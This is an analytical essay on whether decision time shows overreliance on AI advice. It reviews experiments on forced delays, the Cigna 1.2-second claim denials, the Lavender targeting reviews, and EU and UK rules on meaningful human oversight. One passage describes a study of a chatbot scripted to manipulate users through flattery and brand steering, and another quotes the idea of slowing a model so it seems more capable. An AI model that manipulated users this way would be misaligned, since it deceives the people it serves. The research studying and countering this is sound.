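How long the volunteers took is unclear. The paper's text gives an average of 3.60 minutes, but a table labels the same figure as seconds. Since the researchers converted the times to logarithms, 3.6 may be an average of logarithms. If those were natural logarithms of seconds, the typical time was about 37 seconds. The uncertainty doesn't affect the correlation, but it makes it hard to use the result to recommend a minimum decision time.

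### Forecasters who use AI

There is little evidence on how long forecasters deliberate when they use AI. Researchers have begun to study these forecasters in other ways, but it is hard to find experiments that record both how long they deliberated and how well they used the advice.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One version gave advice modeled on the habits of top forecasters, and another was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). Users of both versions were between 24% and 28% more accurate than people who had a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. Without one unusual question, the good advice improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed advice by 29%. The headline results concern only accuracy, but researchers could use the same design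 to test whether people who deliberate longer are better at correcting flawed advice.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how people used AI in forecasting. The forecasters worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events, and each entered their own forecast. After watching how the AI users worked, Ming sorted them into three groups and compared them with forecasters who had no AI. The scores below are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where someone who always says 50% scores 25.

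| Forecasters | Number | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 35 | 14.7 |
| **Mostly adopted the AI's answer** | 24 | 10.4 |
| **Used the AI to check a guess of their own** | 9 | 31.7 |
| **Reasoned back and forth with the AI** | 9 | 3.8 |
| **AI alone (average of four models)** | – | 5.5 |

Ming doesn't report decision times, but the results suggest why they might mislead. People who checked a guess against the AI did worse than those who mostly copied it, and worse than someone who always said 50%. According to Ming, they used the AI to confirm their guesses rather than to challenge them. They might well have taken longer than the copiers, and so appeared more careful.

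These groups are too small and too loosely defined to support much more than that. Ming assigned people to them after the fact, so the differences in accuracy may come from the people and not from how they used the AI. The label for the largest group is also doubtful. The weakest of the four models scored 7.1 on its own, so people in that group should have scored better than 10.4 if they had copied the AI's answers. They may have asked it poor questions or changed its answers more than the label implies.

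### When the machine is slow

Apart from the user's deliberation time, the machine's delay can also affect whether people take advice. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In most of them, participants read that a colleague or an algorithm had produced a prediction either quickly or after a long pause, then judged how accurate it was.

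People generally trusted slow predictions more when they came from a person and less when they came from an algorithm. In one study, about sales forecasts, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were:

| Source | Fast prediction | Slow prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Colleague** | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| **Algorithm** | 4.91 | 4.69 |

The effect was much larger for people than for algorithms. Efendić and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the task seems. Participants saw a long pause as a sign of effort from both people and algorithms. But most thought forecasting was difficult for a person and easy for an algorithm, so effort seemed a reason to expect a better answer only from a person.

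In two smaller studies, participants were told whether each prediction was easy or difficult. When it was difficult, they preferred slow predictions, and the overall preference for fast algorithms was no longer statistically significant. People may therefore be more patient with a machine if they believe its task is hard.

People's negative reaction to slow algorithms also seems to grow with experience. In a study of football predictions, each participant saw 12 predictions, either all fast or all slow. Ratings of the fast ones hardly changed, from 4.77 on the first prediction to 4.74 on the last, while ratings of the slow ones fell from 4.33 to 3.96.

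In the final study, Efendić and colleagues showed 200 people an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, each with a randomly assigned response time, stated as either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13. Participants then chose three predictions and earned a small bonus for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of their choices, although the stated times did not indicate which predictions were better.

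Participants in these studies mostly read about delays rather than experiencing them, so a real ten-second wait might annoy them more, or they might not notice it. Either way, a company that compares acceptance times across two systems needs to know how fast each system responds. If timing starts when the user asks for advice, the acceptance time includes the system's delay. If it starts when the advice appears, a slow system could still make users more hesitant, and their doubts about the delay would look like extra care over the advice in the data.

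## Does making people wait reduce overreliance?

People who answer quickly differ from people who answer slowly in skill, effort and which cases they find easy. An experiment can remove these differences by randomly choosing who has to wait. If haste causes overreliance, people who have to wait should accept wrong advice less often.

A forced delay can come before the advice appears or between the advice and the final answer. A physician waiting for an AI's reading has only the film to look at, and may form an opinion before seeing the AI's. If the delay comes after the reading appears, and the physician can't click "accept" for ten seconds, they can use that time to compare the reading with the film.

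When the delay occurs also affects what a log records. A physician who studies the film while waiting for the automated reading may then accept a matching reading in two seconds, so a better check is logged as a faster acceptance. If the accept button is instead locked for ten seconds after the reading appears, every acceptance takes at least ten seconds, even if the physician ignores the film during that time.

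### What a forced delay can show

Suppose a hospital withholds the AI's reading for 30 seconds from a random half of its physicians. Physicians in that half accept 40% of wrong readings, compared with 50% in the other half. The hospital also timed everyone beforehand, so it can split the results by usual speed:

| Usual speed | Wrong readings accepted, no wait | Wrong readings accepted, 30-second wait |
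|---|---|---|
| **Quick** | 50% | 50% |
| **Slow** | 50% | 30% |
| **All** | 50% | 40% |

The delay reduced overreliance, but only among the slow physicians, perhaps because they studied the film during the wait while the quick ones checked their messages. Without the delay, the quick physicians did no worse than the slow ones. An auditor who saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that quick acceptance at this hospital is a sign of carelessness.

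A delay that doesn't reduce overreliance is also hard to interpret. People may not have used the extra time to deliberate. Or they may have thought hard but lacked the knowledge to see the error, like the residents who took 20 seconds longer per case when told to be thorough but were no more accurate.

Overreliance can also fall even if people don't check the advice. If a wait annoys them and lowers their opinion of the AI, they will reject more of its advice, right or wrong. So researchers also need to measure how a delay affects acceptance of correct advice.

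Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest thinking of cognitive forcing, or designs that make people think before they can accept advice, as a change in costs. In the earlier example of the clerk, a one-minute check cost 50 cents and prevented an average of 9 cents' worth of errors. Suppose the software now locks the "accept" button for 55 seconds after showing each code. The clerk has to wait that long anyway, so a check takes only five more seconds, which cost about four cents. Checking becomes the better choice for the clerk, but the company now pays 50 cents an invoice to avoid 9 cents' worth of errors.

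The clerk might still not check. With a lock, skipping the check no longer saves time, but it still saves mental effort.

### Waiting before the advice appears

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* that fast responses suit word processors but perhaps not parole decisions. In online and in-person experiments, they varied how quickly an algorithm responded when helping people make simple visual judgments.

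Park and colleagues found that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the algorithm was slower. This pattern is consistent with a useful delay, since a general dislike of slow software would have reduced reliance on both. These participants experienced the delay and could use it to work on the problem, unlike most of the people who trusted slow algorithms less in the studies by Efendić and colleagues.

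*Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020), a thesis on the same experiments, reports that people interviewed after the in-person sessions often said they had spent the wait thinking about the task. They also said they had compared how they and the algorithm arrived at their estimates.

The result concerns good and bad algorithms, though, not right and wrong advice from the same algorithm. A participant could have learned over several trials that the algorithm was poor and then ignored it without checking further. Learning this would help someone choose between two AI products, but it wouldn't help a physician find the five wrong readings among 100 from a good product. The benefit was also weaker for bad algorithms, which matter most for overreliance.

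Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a 30-second wait. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one already low in carbohydrates.

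In the version with the wait, participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion and its explanation appeared. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own answer in that time and then compare it with the AI's. They also tested two other forcing designs, one that required a first answer before showing the advice and one that showed the advice only on request. For comparison, some participants saw the advice immediately and others had no AI.

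| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Three forcing designs combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found it when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient by 16 percentage points, a statistically significant difference. On the meals where the AI's advice was wrong, people with these designs still did much worse than people with no AI, so the designs undid a little under half of the harm.

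It is unclear how much of this effect came from the wait alone. Buçinca and colleagues report combined figures for the three designs and found no significant differences among them. But each design had only about 130 judgments of wrong advice, from roughly 44 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between two of them. The experiment is good evidence that the forcing designs as a group reduce overreliance, but weaker evidence that waiting alone does.

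Forcing also did not make people more accurate overall. When people saw the advice immediately, they found the right ingredient in 56% of all meals but only 8% of those where the AI was wrong, which implies about 72% where it was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. These estimates are rough because the published averages are statistically adjusted, but they suggest that people with the forcing designs used correct advice somewhat less, which offset most of their gain when the advice was wrong.

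### What the wait costs

A 30-second wait on each of the 13 meals in a block adds up to six and a half minutes. The study, including 26 meals and several questionnaires, took 15 minutes on average. That is about 35 seconds per meal, only slightly longer than the wait, although participants could do part of the task while waiting. At 30 seconds per film, a radiologist who reads 200 films a day would spend 100 minutes waiting.

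Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed advice immediately (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues do not report separate ratings for the wait design, and they found no significant differences among the three forcing designs.

In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), Buçinca says that participants disliked the interventions. The article also quotes a prediction that professionals in healthcare or law may tolerate this friction, while consumers will usually abandon a system that makes them think harder. Studies with paid participants can't test this prediction, because participants have to finish the task whether or not they like the system.

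People who dislike hard thinking may benefit less from forcing, though the evidence is mixed. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing reduced overreliance from 77% to 57% in the high group, while the fall from 50% to 37% in the low group was not statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient by about as much in the low group (9% to 26%) as in the high group (8% to 29%). The groups differed more clearly in complete answers, those with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, which rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group.

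The group that enjoyed thinking also overrelied more to begin with, probably because the other group made more mistakes of its own. Someone who ignores the AI's wrong ingredient and picks a different wrong one hasn't overrelied, even though they haven't checked very well.

### Withholding advice until the person is ready

Some designs delay the advice without imposing a fixed wait. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, participants could press a key to see its answer when they wanted it. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs.

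People who gave their own answer first and then saw the AI contradict it followed the AI less than people who saw its answer from the start. They were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but less so when they accepted right advice. When people could ask for the AI's answer, they followed it more often if they had asked. None of the designs significantly changed overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues conclude that withholding advice can reduce overreliance but also make people reject more right advice.

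With an AI this accurate, even a small drop in the acceptance of right advice matters a lot. In 1,000 pairs, the AI would be wrong on about 75 and right on about 925. A design that lowered the acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points would prevent nine errors. If it also lowered the acceptance of right advice by one percentage point, it would cause about nine new errors, because there are only two possible answers and anyone who rejects the right one is wrong. So when an AI is very accurate, a delay improves people's decisions only if it lowers their acceptance of wrong advice much more than their acceptance of right advice.

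This may also be why Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. If the radiologist with 200 films had to wait on only 20 of them, the daily wait would fall from 100 minutes to ten, but it is hard to know which 20 to choose.

### A pause after the advice

One way to choose when to make people wait is by how much they trust the AI at that moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had people answer 30 questions with a simulated AI in a two-step workflow. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In a version for doctors, participants accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

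Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays on school science questions with two possible answers, with about 30 people in each condition. They tried a different delay for each problem:

- When trust was above 8, participants saw the AI's answer, read a request to consider it carefully, and had to wait ten seconds before giving a final answer.
- When trust was below 5, participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the AI's answer appeared. The software did no extra work in that time.

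The pause after the advice reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was high. The "thinking" message had little effect on the combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, even when trust was low, and didn't improve accuracy.

The experiment can't establish that waits work better after the advice than before it, because the delays also came at different levels of trust and aimed to fix opposite mistakes. Nobody had a pause after the advice when their trust was low, or a "thinking" message when it was high.

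It is also unclear how much the pause helps. Srinivasan and Thomason show the effect in a graph but give no number or significance test for it in the text. In their similar experiments with explanations, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough high-trust or low-trust decisions to score individually, so a few participants could have strongly influenced the results.

The request to consider the advice carefully may have caused some of the benefit. To separate the effect of the request from that of the extra time, the experiment would have needed a group that got the request without the pause. Every participant, with or without the later pause, had to wait ten seconds before giving a first answer, so the pause is unlikely to have helped simply by giving people their first real chance to read the question.

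In another of the paper's results, some participants got an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was low, and they rejected correct advice less often. To encourage reading, the software also made them wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before giving a final answer. The comparison group had neither the explanation nor the wait, so the extra time might explain part of the improvement.

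Outside an experiment, software would have to estimate how much the user trusts it before deciding when to impose a pause. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the interaction so far, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. A hospital could ask physicians to rate their trust after every film, but that would also take time, and physicians rarely learn right away whether the AI was correct.

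### More time without a forced wait

Giving people more time is different from making them wait. Swaroop and colleagues' participants overrelied less on one-step advice when there was no countdown, but they could still answer each puzzle as soon as they liked. Removing a deadline helps people who want to check the advice but don't have time. A forced wait also gives time to people who didn't intend to check, and they may not use it to do so.

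Extra time after the advice may also do little if the advice has already shaped how a person sees the case. This is anchoring, the tendency of later judgments to stay close to a starting point. A physician who has read "fluid, left base" may spend ten more seconds looking at the left base and become more certain of seeing fluid there. A wait before the advice avoids this problem because the person can first consider the case without it.

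The evidence for waiting in particular is weaker than Srinivasan and Thomason imply when they describe designs that make people deliberate as effective against overreliance. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) by Rastogi and colleagues. Park and colleagues found that people followed bad algorithms only "somewhat less", and Buçinca and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of waiting.

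### Forcing designs that failed

Asking people to do more than wait doesn't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser tool that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them, for example by flattering them or favoring a brand. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that was scripted to use such tricks.

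Participants without the tool followed 71.7% of the recommendations that the chatbot had steered them towards. Those who got a warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. A third group, who got the same warning but also had to write a response, followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. With about 30 people per group, the experiment can't show that writing a response made the warning less effective, but it also provides no evidence that the extra effort helped.

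Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced into these judgments, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. The result counts against the idea that forcing works everywhere, but it isn't direct evidence about waiting, because Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't say whether any of the three designs was a delay.

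Any kind of forcing may have difficulty reducing overreliance on a task like that. As with predicting which students will drop out, a second look may reveal nothing new, and more thought may only produce more reasons for the AI's answer.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a more encouraging study from computer security, in which warnings that temporarily blocked a risky action made people two to three times as likely to make an informed decision. They also note that people get used to repeated warnings, and that changing a warning's appearance slows this down. A delay that a physician meets on every film could wear off in the same way. After a few weeks, the physician might spend the wait answering email. The experiments with meals and science questions each lasted well under an hour, so they can't show whether this happens.

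### When people take a slow reply as a good one

A wait before the advice may also change what people think of the AI. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people each do three writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, such as improving a slogan or finding what was missing from a memo about whether to accept a new job. The researchers randomly assigned each person a delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every reply began to appear. The words then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

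People who waited two seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited nine or 20 seconds. Many of those who waited longer thought the AI was deliberating, although some long waits led to frustration or doubts about the system's reliability. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the content wasn't strictly identical at every speed, although Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes it that way. Better replies are still an unlikely explanation for the higher ratings, because the same model answered everyone and wait times were assigned at random.

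Delays could increase overreliance if people assume a slow answer is a careful one and check it less. Neuroscience News raises the possibility of "undue trust in slower systems", and Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer who wanted a model to appear more powerful "could just make it slow". Tan also worried that replies could arrive so fast that people don't read them.

However, higher ratings don't necessarily lead to more reliance. Participants wrote prompts and copied text about as often at every speed. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted wrong advice, so their experiment can't show whether the delay increased or reduced overreliance.

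The "thinking" message in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment is a closer test, because it used a false sign of effort to try to get people to accept more correct advice. It had little success. Those participants had just seen how often the AI was right, and a low trust rating usually meant that it had recently been wrong. A ten-second pause may have little influence on people who have that evidence. Tan and colleagues' participants got no such feedback and were doing tasks with no single right answer, so they had less evidence for judging quality. Advice on a career decision may also seem to require some time, even from a machine, unlike the forecasts that Efendić and colleagues' participants preferred to get quickly.

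A delay can also discourage checking if it slows people down as they examine the evidence. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment with a data-visualization tool in which adding half a second to every action made people explore less of the data and learn less from it. The equivalent for a radiologist would be a short lag whenever they moved to another image in a scan. The lag would increase the recorded time and make each look at the evidence slower.

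### Comparing the delays

The experiments varied so many things at once that it is hard to say which kind of wait works best.

| Study | Where the delay fell | Length | What people could do meanwhile | Wrong advice | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Park and colleagues** | Before the advice | Slower or faster algorithm | Think about the task | Followed bad algorithms somewhat less | Followed good algorithms more |
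| **Buçinca and colleagues** | Before the advice | 30 s | Study the meal | Accepted less (64% to 48%, three designs combined) | Probably used slightly less |
| **Kokje and colleagues, advice after a conflicting answer** | Before the advice | Until the first answer | Compare the faces | Accepted less | Accepted less |
| **Srinivasan and Thomason, high trust** | After the advice | 10 s | Compare the question and the advice | Accepted less | No separate result, but accuracy rose |
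| **Srinivasan and Thomason, low trust** | Before the advice | 10 s | Reconsider the question | No clear benefit | No clear benefit |
| **Tan and colleagues** | Before the reply | 2, 9 or 20 s | Wait for the reply | Not measured | Not measured |

Time to think seems to reduce overreliance in some tasks, mostly ones where people can find the error by looking again. Only Park and colleagues found that a wait made people follow good advice more and bad advice less, and they were comparing whole algorithms. These results moderately support the view that haste causes some overreliance. They give much weaker support to the idea that a hospital could identify careless physicians by their short decision times, since none of these experiments tested whether the people who were naturally fastest benefited most from waiting.

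Researchers could test whether people accept advice quickly out of carelessness or skill by letting them work at their own pace first, then making a random half of them wait. If carelessness is the reason, the delay should prevent the most errors among people who had been unusually quick for the cases they were judging. If skill is the reason, the delay should slow those people down but prevent few errors.

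Hiding the case from some participants during the wait would also help. People who see a blank screen for ten seconds wait as long as people who can study the film, but they can't use the time to check it. If both groups then rejected the same number of wrong readings, the benefit would have to come from something other than a second look, such as a break in the habit of clicking "accept".

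## Can review times prove that a human really decided?

Journalists, lawyers and regulators sometimes cite the seconds spent per case as evidence that a person rubber-stamped a machine's decision. Unlike experimenters, they can't make half of the reviewers wait before deciding and then compare the results. They usually have only an average review time or someone's recollection, and must work out what a reviewer could have done in that time.

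Two widely reported review times are 1.2 seconds per insurance claim at Cigna and about 20 seconds per bombing target in the Israeli military's use of a system called Lavender. What we can infer from them depends on what the reviewer was supposed to check and whether anyone could have checked it earlier or for many cases at once.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In the process they used, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), software compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the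 claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna, called a medical director, who can sign the denial.

Doctors may have spent more or less than the average of 1.2 seconds on any given claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches and that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or 0.2 seconds each. A doctor who handled 49 claims in ten seconds and then studied one more for 50 seconds would average 1.2 seconds per claim.

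However, the average limits how many claims could have had a real check. If a check takes at least 30 seconds, at most 4% of the claims could have had one, since any more would push the average above 1.2 seconds. If a check takes only five seconds, the limit is 24%.

The number of claims also limits how long the average review could have taken, even if nobody timed the reviews. According to the company's records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who spent eight hours each weekday on these claims alone would have had just under ten seconds per claim.

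Batch review could explain such speed if the doctor only had to confirm that the codes didn't match. Someone who knows the policy on vitamin D tests might scan 50 diagnosis codes in a minute and notice one that should have been on the list. But finding out whether a particular patient needed the test may require reading their file. Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors didn't see patient records in this process. If so, review time hardly matters, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on the codes still wouldn't know what was in the file.

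A longer review may not catch the error either. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, another Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because the records showed no *previous* deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

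Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. On its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says that 94% of the claims are paid automatically and that medical directors review the ones whose codes don't match. It also says the process involves no algorithms or AI, and in its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The label makes little difference here, because the software still picks out the claims to deny and a doctor accepts or rejects the result.

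In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that it wouldn't support the plaintiffs' claims even if it were accurate. According to Cigna, medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected published research.

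This argument relies on earlier review. Whoever wrote the vitamin D policy had presumably thought about which patients need the test, so the medical director didn't have to start again with every claim. That is reasonable if the policy has few exceptions. But it means most of the medical judgment came before the claim arrived, and the doctor who signed the denial may have added very little.

It would help to know how often medical directors refused to sign proposed denials. If they rejected one in ten, they must have been looking at something, however fast they were. But the company's spreadsheets, as former Cigna doctors explained them to ProPublica, count only denials, so the refusal rate can't be calculated from them.

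Appeals are a poor way to check whether denials were correct. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In a later article on a congressional inquiry, ProPublica cites a reversal rate of about 80% for appeals of a different kind of denial, in which the insurer refuses approval before treatment. If 80% of PxDx appeals also succeeded, they would expose errors in 4% of all denials. The other 95% would remain untested, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

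The lawsuit, a proposed class action in California, depends less on the review time than on what Cigna had promised. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and all claims by three of the six plaintiffs. He let the other three continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members or violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News (2025) attributes his decision to let them continue to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Judges generally assume the alleged facts are true when they rule on a motion to dismiss, so the ruling didn't settle whether the 1.2-second figure was accurate.

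Another plaintiff dropped out in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the parties submitted a proposed *Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which the plaintiffs would ask the court to certify the class by October 29, 2026, and Cigna would respond in January 2027. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. These may eventually show what the doctors had on their screens, which would be more useful than a better estimate of the average review time.

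### Twenty seconds per target

The review time reported for Lavender comes from recollection, not measurement. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They described Lavender as an AI system that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said they would normally spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing. Common Dreams quotes a source called B. as saying it took "just a few seconds".

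According to Abraham, officers used the twenty seconds to make sure that the target was male, which a person could plausibly do in that time from a name, a photograph or a recording. Twenty seconds is too short to examine the evidence that someone belongs to an armed group. An officer reading four words a second could read about 80 words and would have no time left to compare them with anything.

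What the officers checked therefore reveals more than how long they took. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman the system marked by mistake, but not a man it wrongly linked to Hamas. Abraham reports that the officers knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked in error, and a check of their sex would have missed every man among them.

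Earlier review could in principle explain the 20 seconds. If one analyst had spent an hour on the evidence, a second officer might need only a moment to confirm the result. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026, the Israeli military (IDF, 2024) says that an analyst must independently examine the intelligence, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. It calls Lavender a database that helps analysts cross-reference sources, and says that a person's inclusion in it can't be the sole basis for an attack. The IDF also told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorists.

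Abraham's sources contradict this. They say that early in the war, officers had blanket approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind them. If so, there may have been no check before the 20-second review. The military's document describes what its procedures require but gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many suggestions they rejected. Both accounts could be accurate if the rules required an examination that officers under pressure didn't carry out.

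More precise timing wouldn't show whether the analysts really decided. It would help to have records of which intelligence files they opened before approving a target and how many people they removed from the lists.

The number of targets also matters. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Ben Daniel's commentary *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature shows very little about who is being killed or why. It also argues that the laws of war treat attacks one at a time and so can miss the total effect of thousands of them. Reviewing each target for longer would not answer this second objection.

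### What the law asks of a human reviewer

In Europe, whether a human really decided has legal consequences. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may avoid those restrictions by pointing to a human decision-maker, so it has a reason to add a reviewer even if that person does nothing.

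Under guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human oversight of a decision has to be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines don't name review time as an indicator, but the requirement to consider the data makes it relevant in extreme cases, because nobody can consider a 20-page file in two seconds.

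The UK put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't mention review time here either. Under older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output.

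Like speed, routine agreement is an unreliable sign that a reviewer isn't really deciding, because even a careful reviewer will agree almost every time with an AI that is almost always right. The guidance also calls for evidence of a genuine assessment, which partly avoids this problem.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

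Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum review time and doesn't name time as a sign of good or bad oversight. The closest provision is Article 12, which requires remote biometric identification systems to log when each use began and ended and who verified the results. Those logs would give an investigator some timing data, but session length doesn't show how long a person spent checking a match.

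The high-risk duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The Act wouldn't cover either case above anyway, because Cigna's claims are American and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

### Most flagged acceptances can be innocent

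An organization that wants evidence of real oversight might flag every acceptance under five seconds. Suppose a hospital's physicians accept 1,000 AI readings, 10% of them without examination. Physicians accept 90% of the unexamined readings in less than five seconds. They also accept 40% of the examined readings that quickly, because many films are easy or the physician has already studied them.

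| | Under five seconds (flagged) | Five seconds or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unexamined** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Examined** | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| **All** | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

The flag marks 90 of the 100 unexamined acceptances, but it also marks 360 examined ones. Only 20% of the 450 flagged acceptances are unexamined, so a manager who treated each flag as proof of carelessness would be wrong four times out of five.

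The flag is still useful for deciding which acceptances to check. A random acceptance has a 10% chance of being unexamined, compared with 20% for a flagged one and about 2% for an unflagged one.

The result depends heavily on how common unexamined acceptance is. If half of all acceptances were unexamined, about 69% of the flagged ones would be unexamined, with the same cutoff and physicians. The hospital can't know what share of its flagged acceptances are unexamined without already knowing roughly how often its physicians skip the check, which is what it wanted to find out.

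A shorter cutoff makes each flag more reliable but misses more unexamined acceptances. Suppose 100 of 1,000 acceptances are unexamined, and 30% of those take less than one second, compared with 1% of the examined ones. A one-second cutoff would flag 30 unexamined acceptances and nine examined ones. About 77% of the flags would be right, but the cutoff would miss the other 70 unexamined acceptances. A review time too short for any feasible check, such as the time at Cigna that was too short to read a patient's file, is therefore much better evidence than a time that is merely short.

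Looking at many acceptances by the same physician helps only partly. At these rates, a physician who never checks would have about 18 fast acceptances out of 20, and a typical careful physician about eight, so chance alone would rarely make one look like the other. But an unusually skilled physician, or one with unusually easy cases, might also have 18.

### Minimum review times and idle waiting

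If short review times look bad, an organization can forbid them. A hospital might require at least ten seconds on each reading, either by locking the "accept" button until then or by questioning physicians who go faster. But a physician who used to accept readings after two seconds without examining them can just wait the full ten. The log will look better even though the physician catches no more errors than before.

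Like any forced delay, the rule slows down careful physicians. It also deprives the hospital of information, because two-second acceptances, which were at least a reason to look more closely, no longer occur. An auditor might still notice a suspicious number of acceptances at 10.1 seconds, until people learn to vary how long they wait.

Batches make it even easier to meet a minimum review time without reading the claims. If the minimum is ten seconds per claim, a reviewer could open a batch of 50, leave the desk and sign them all about eight minutes later.

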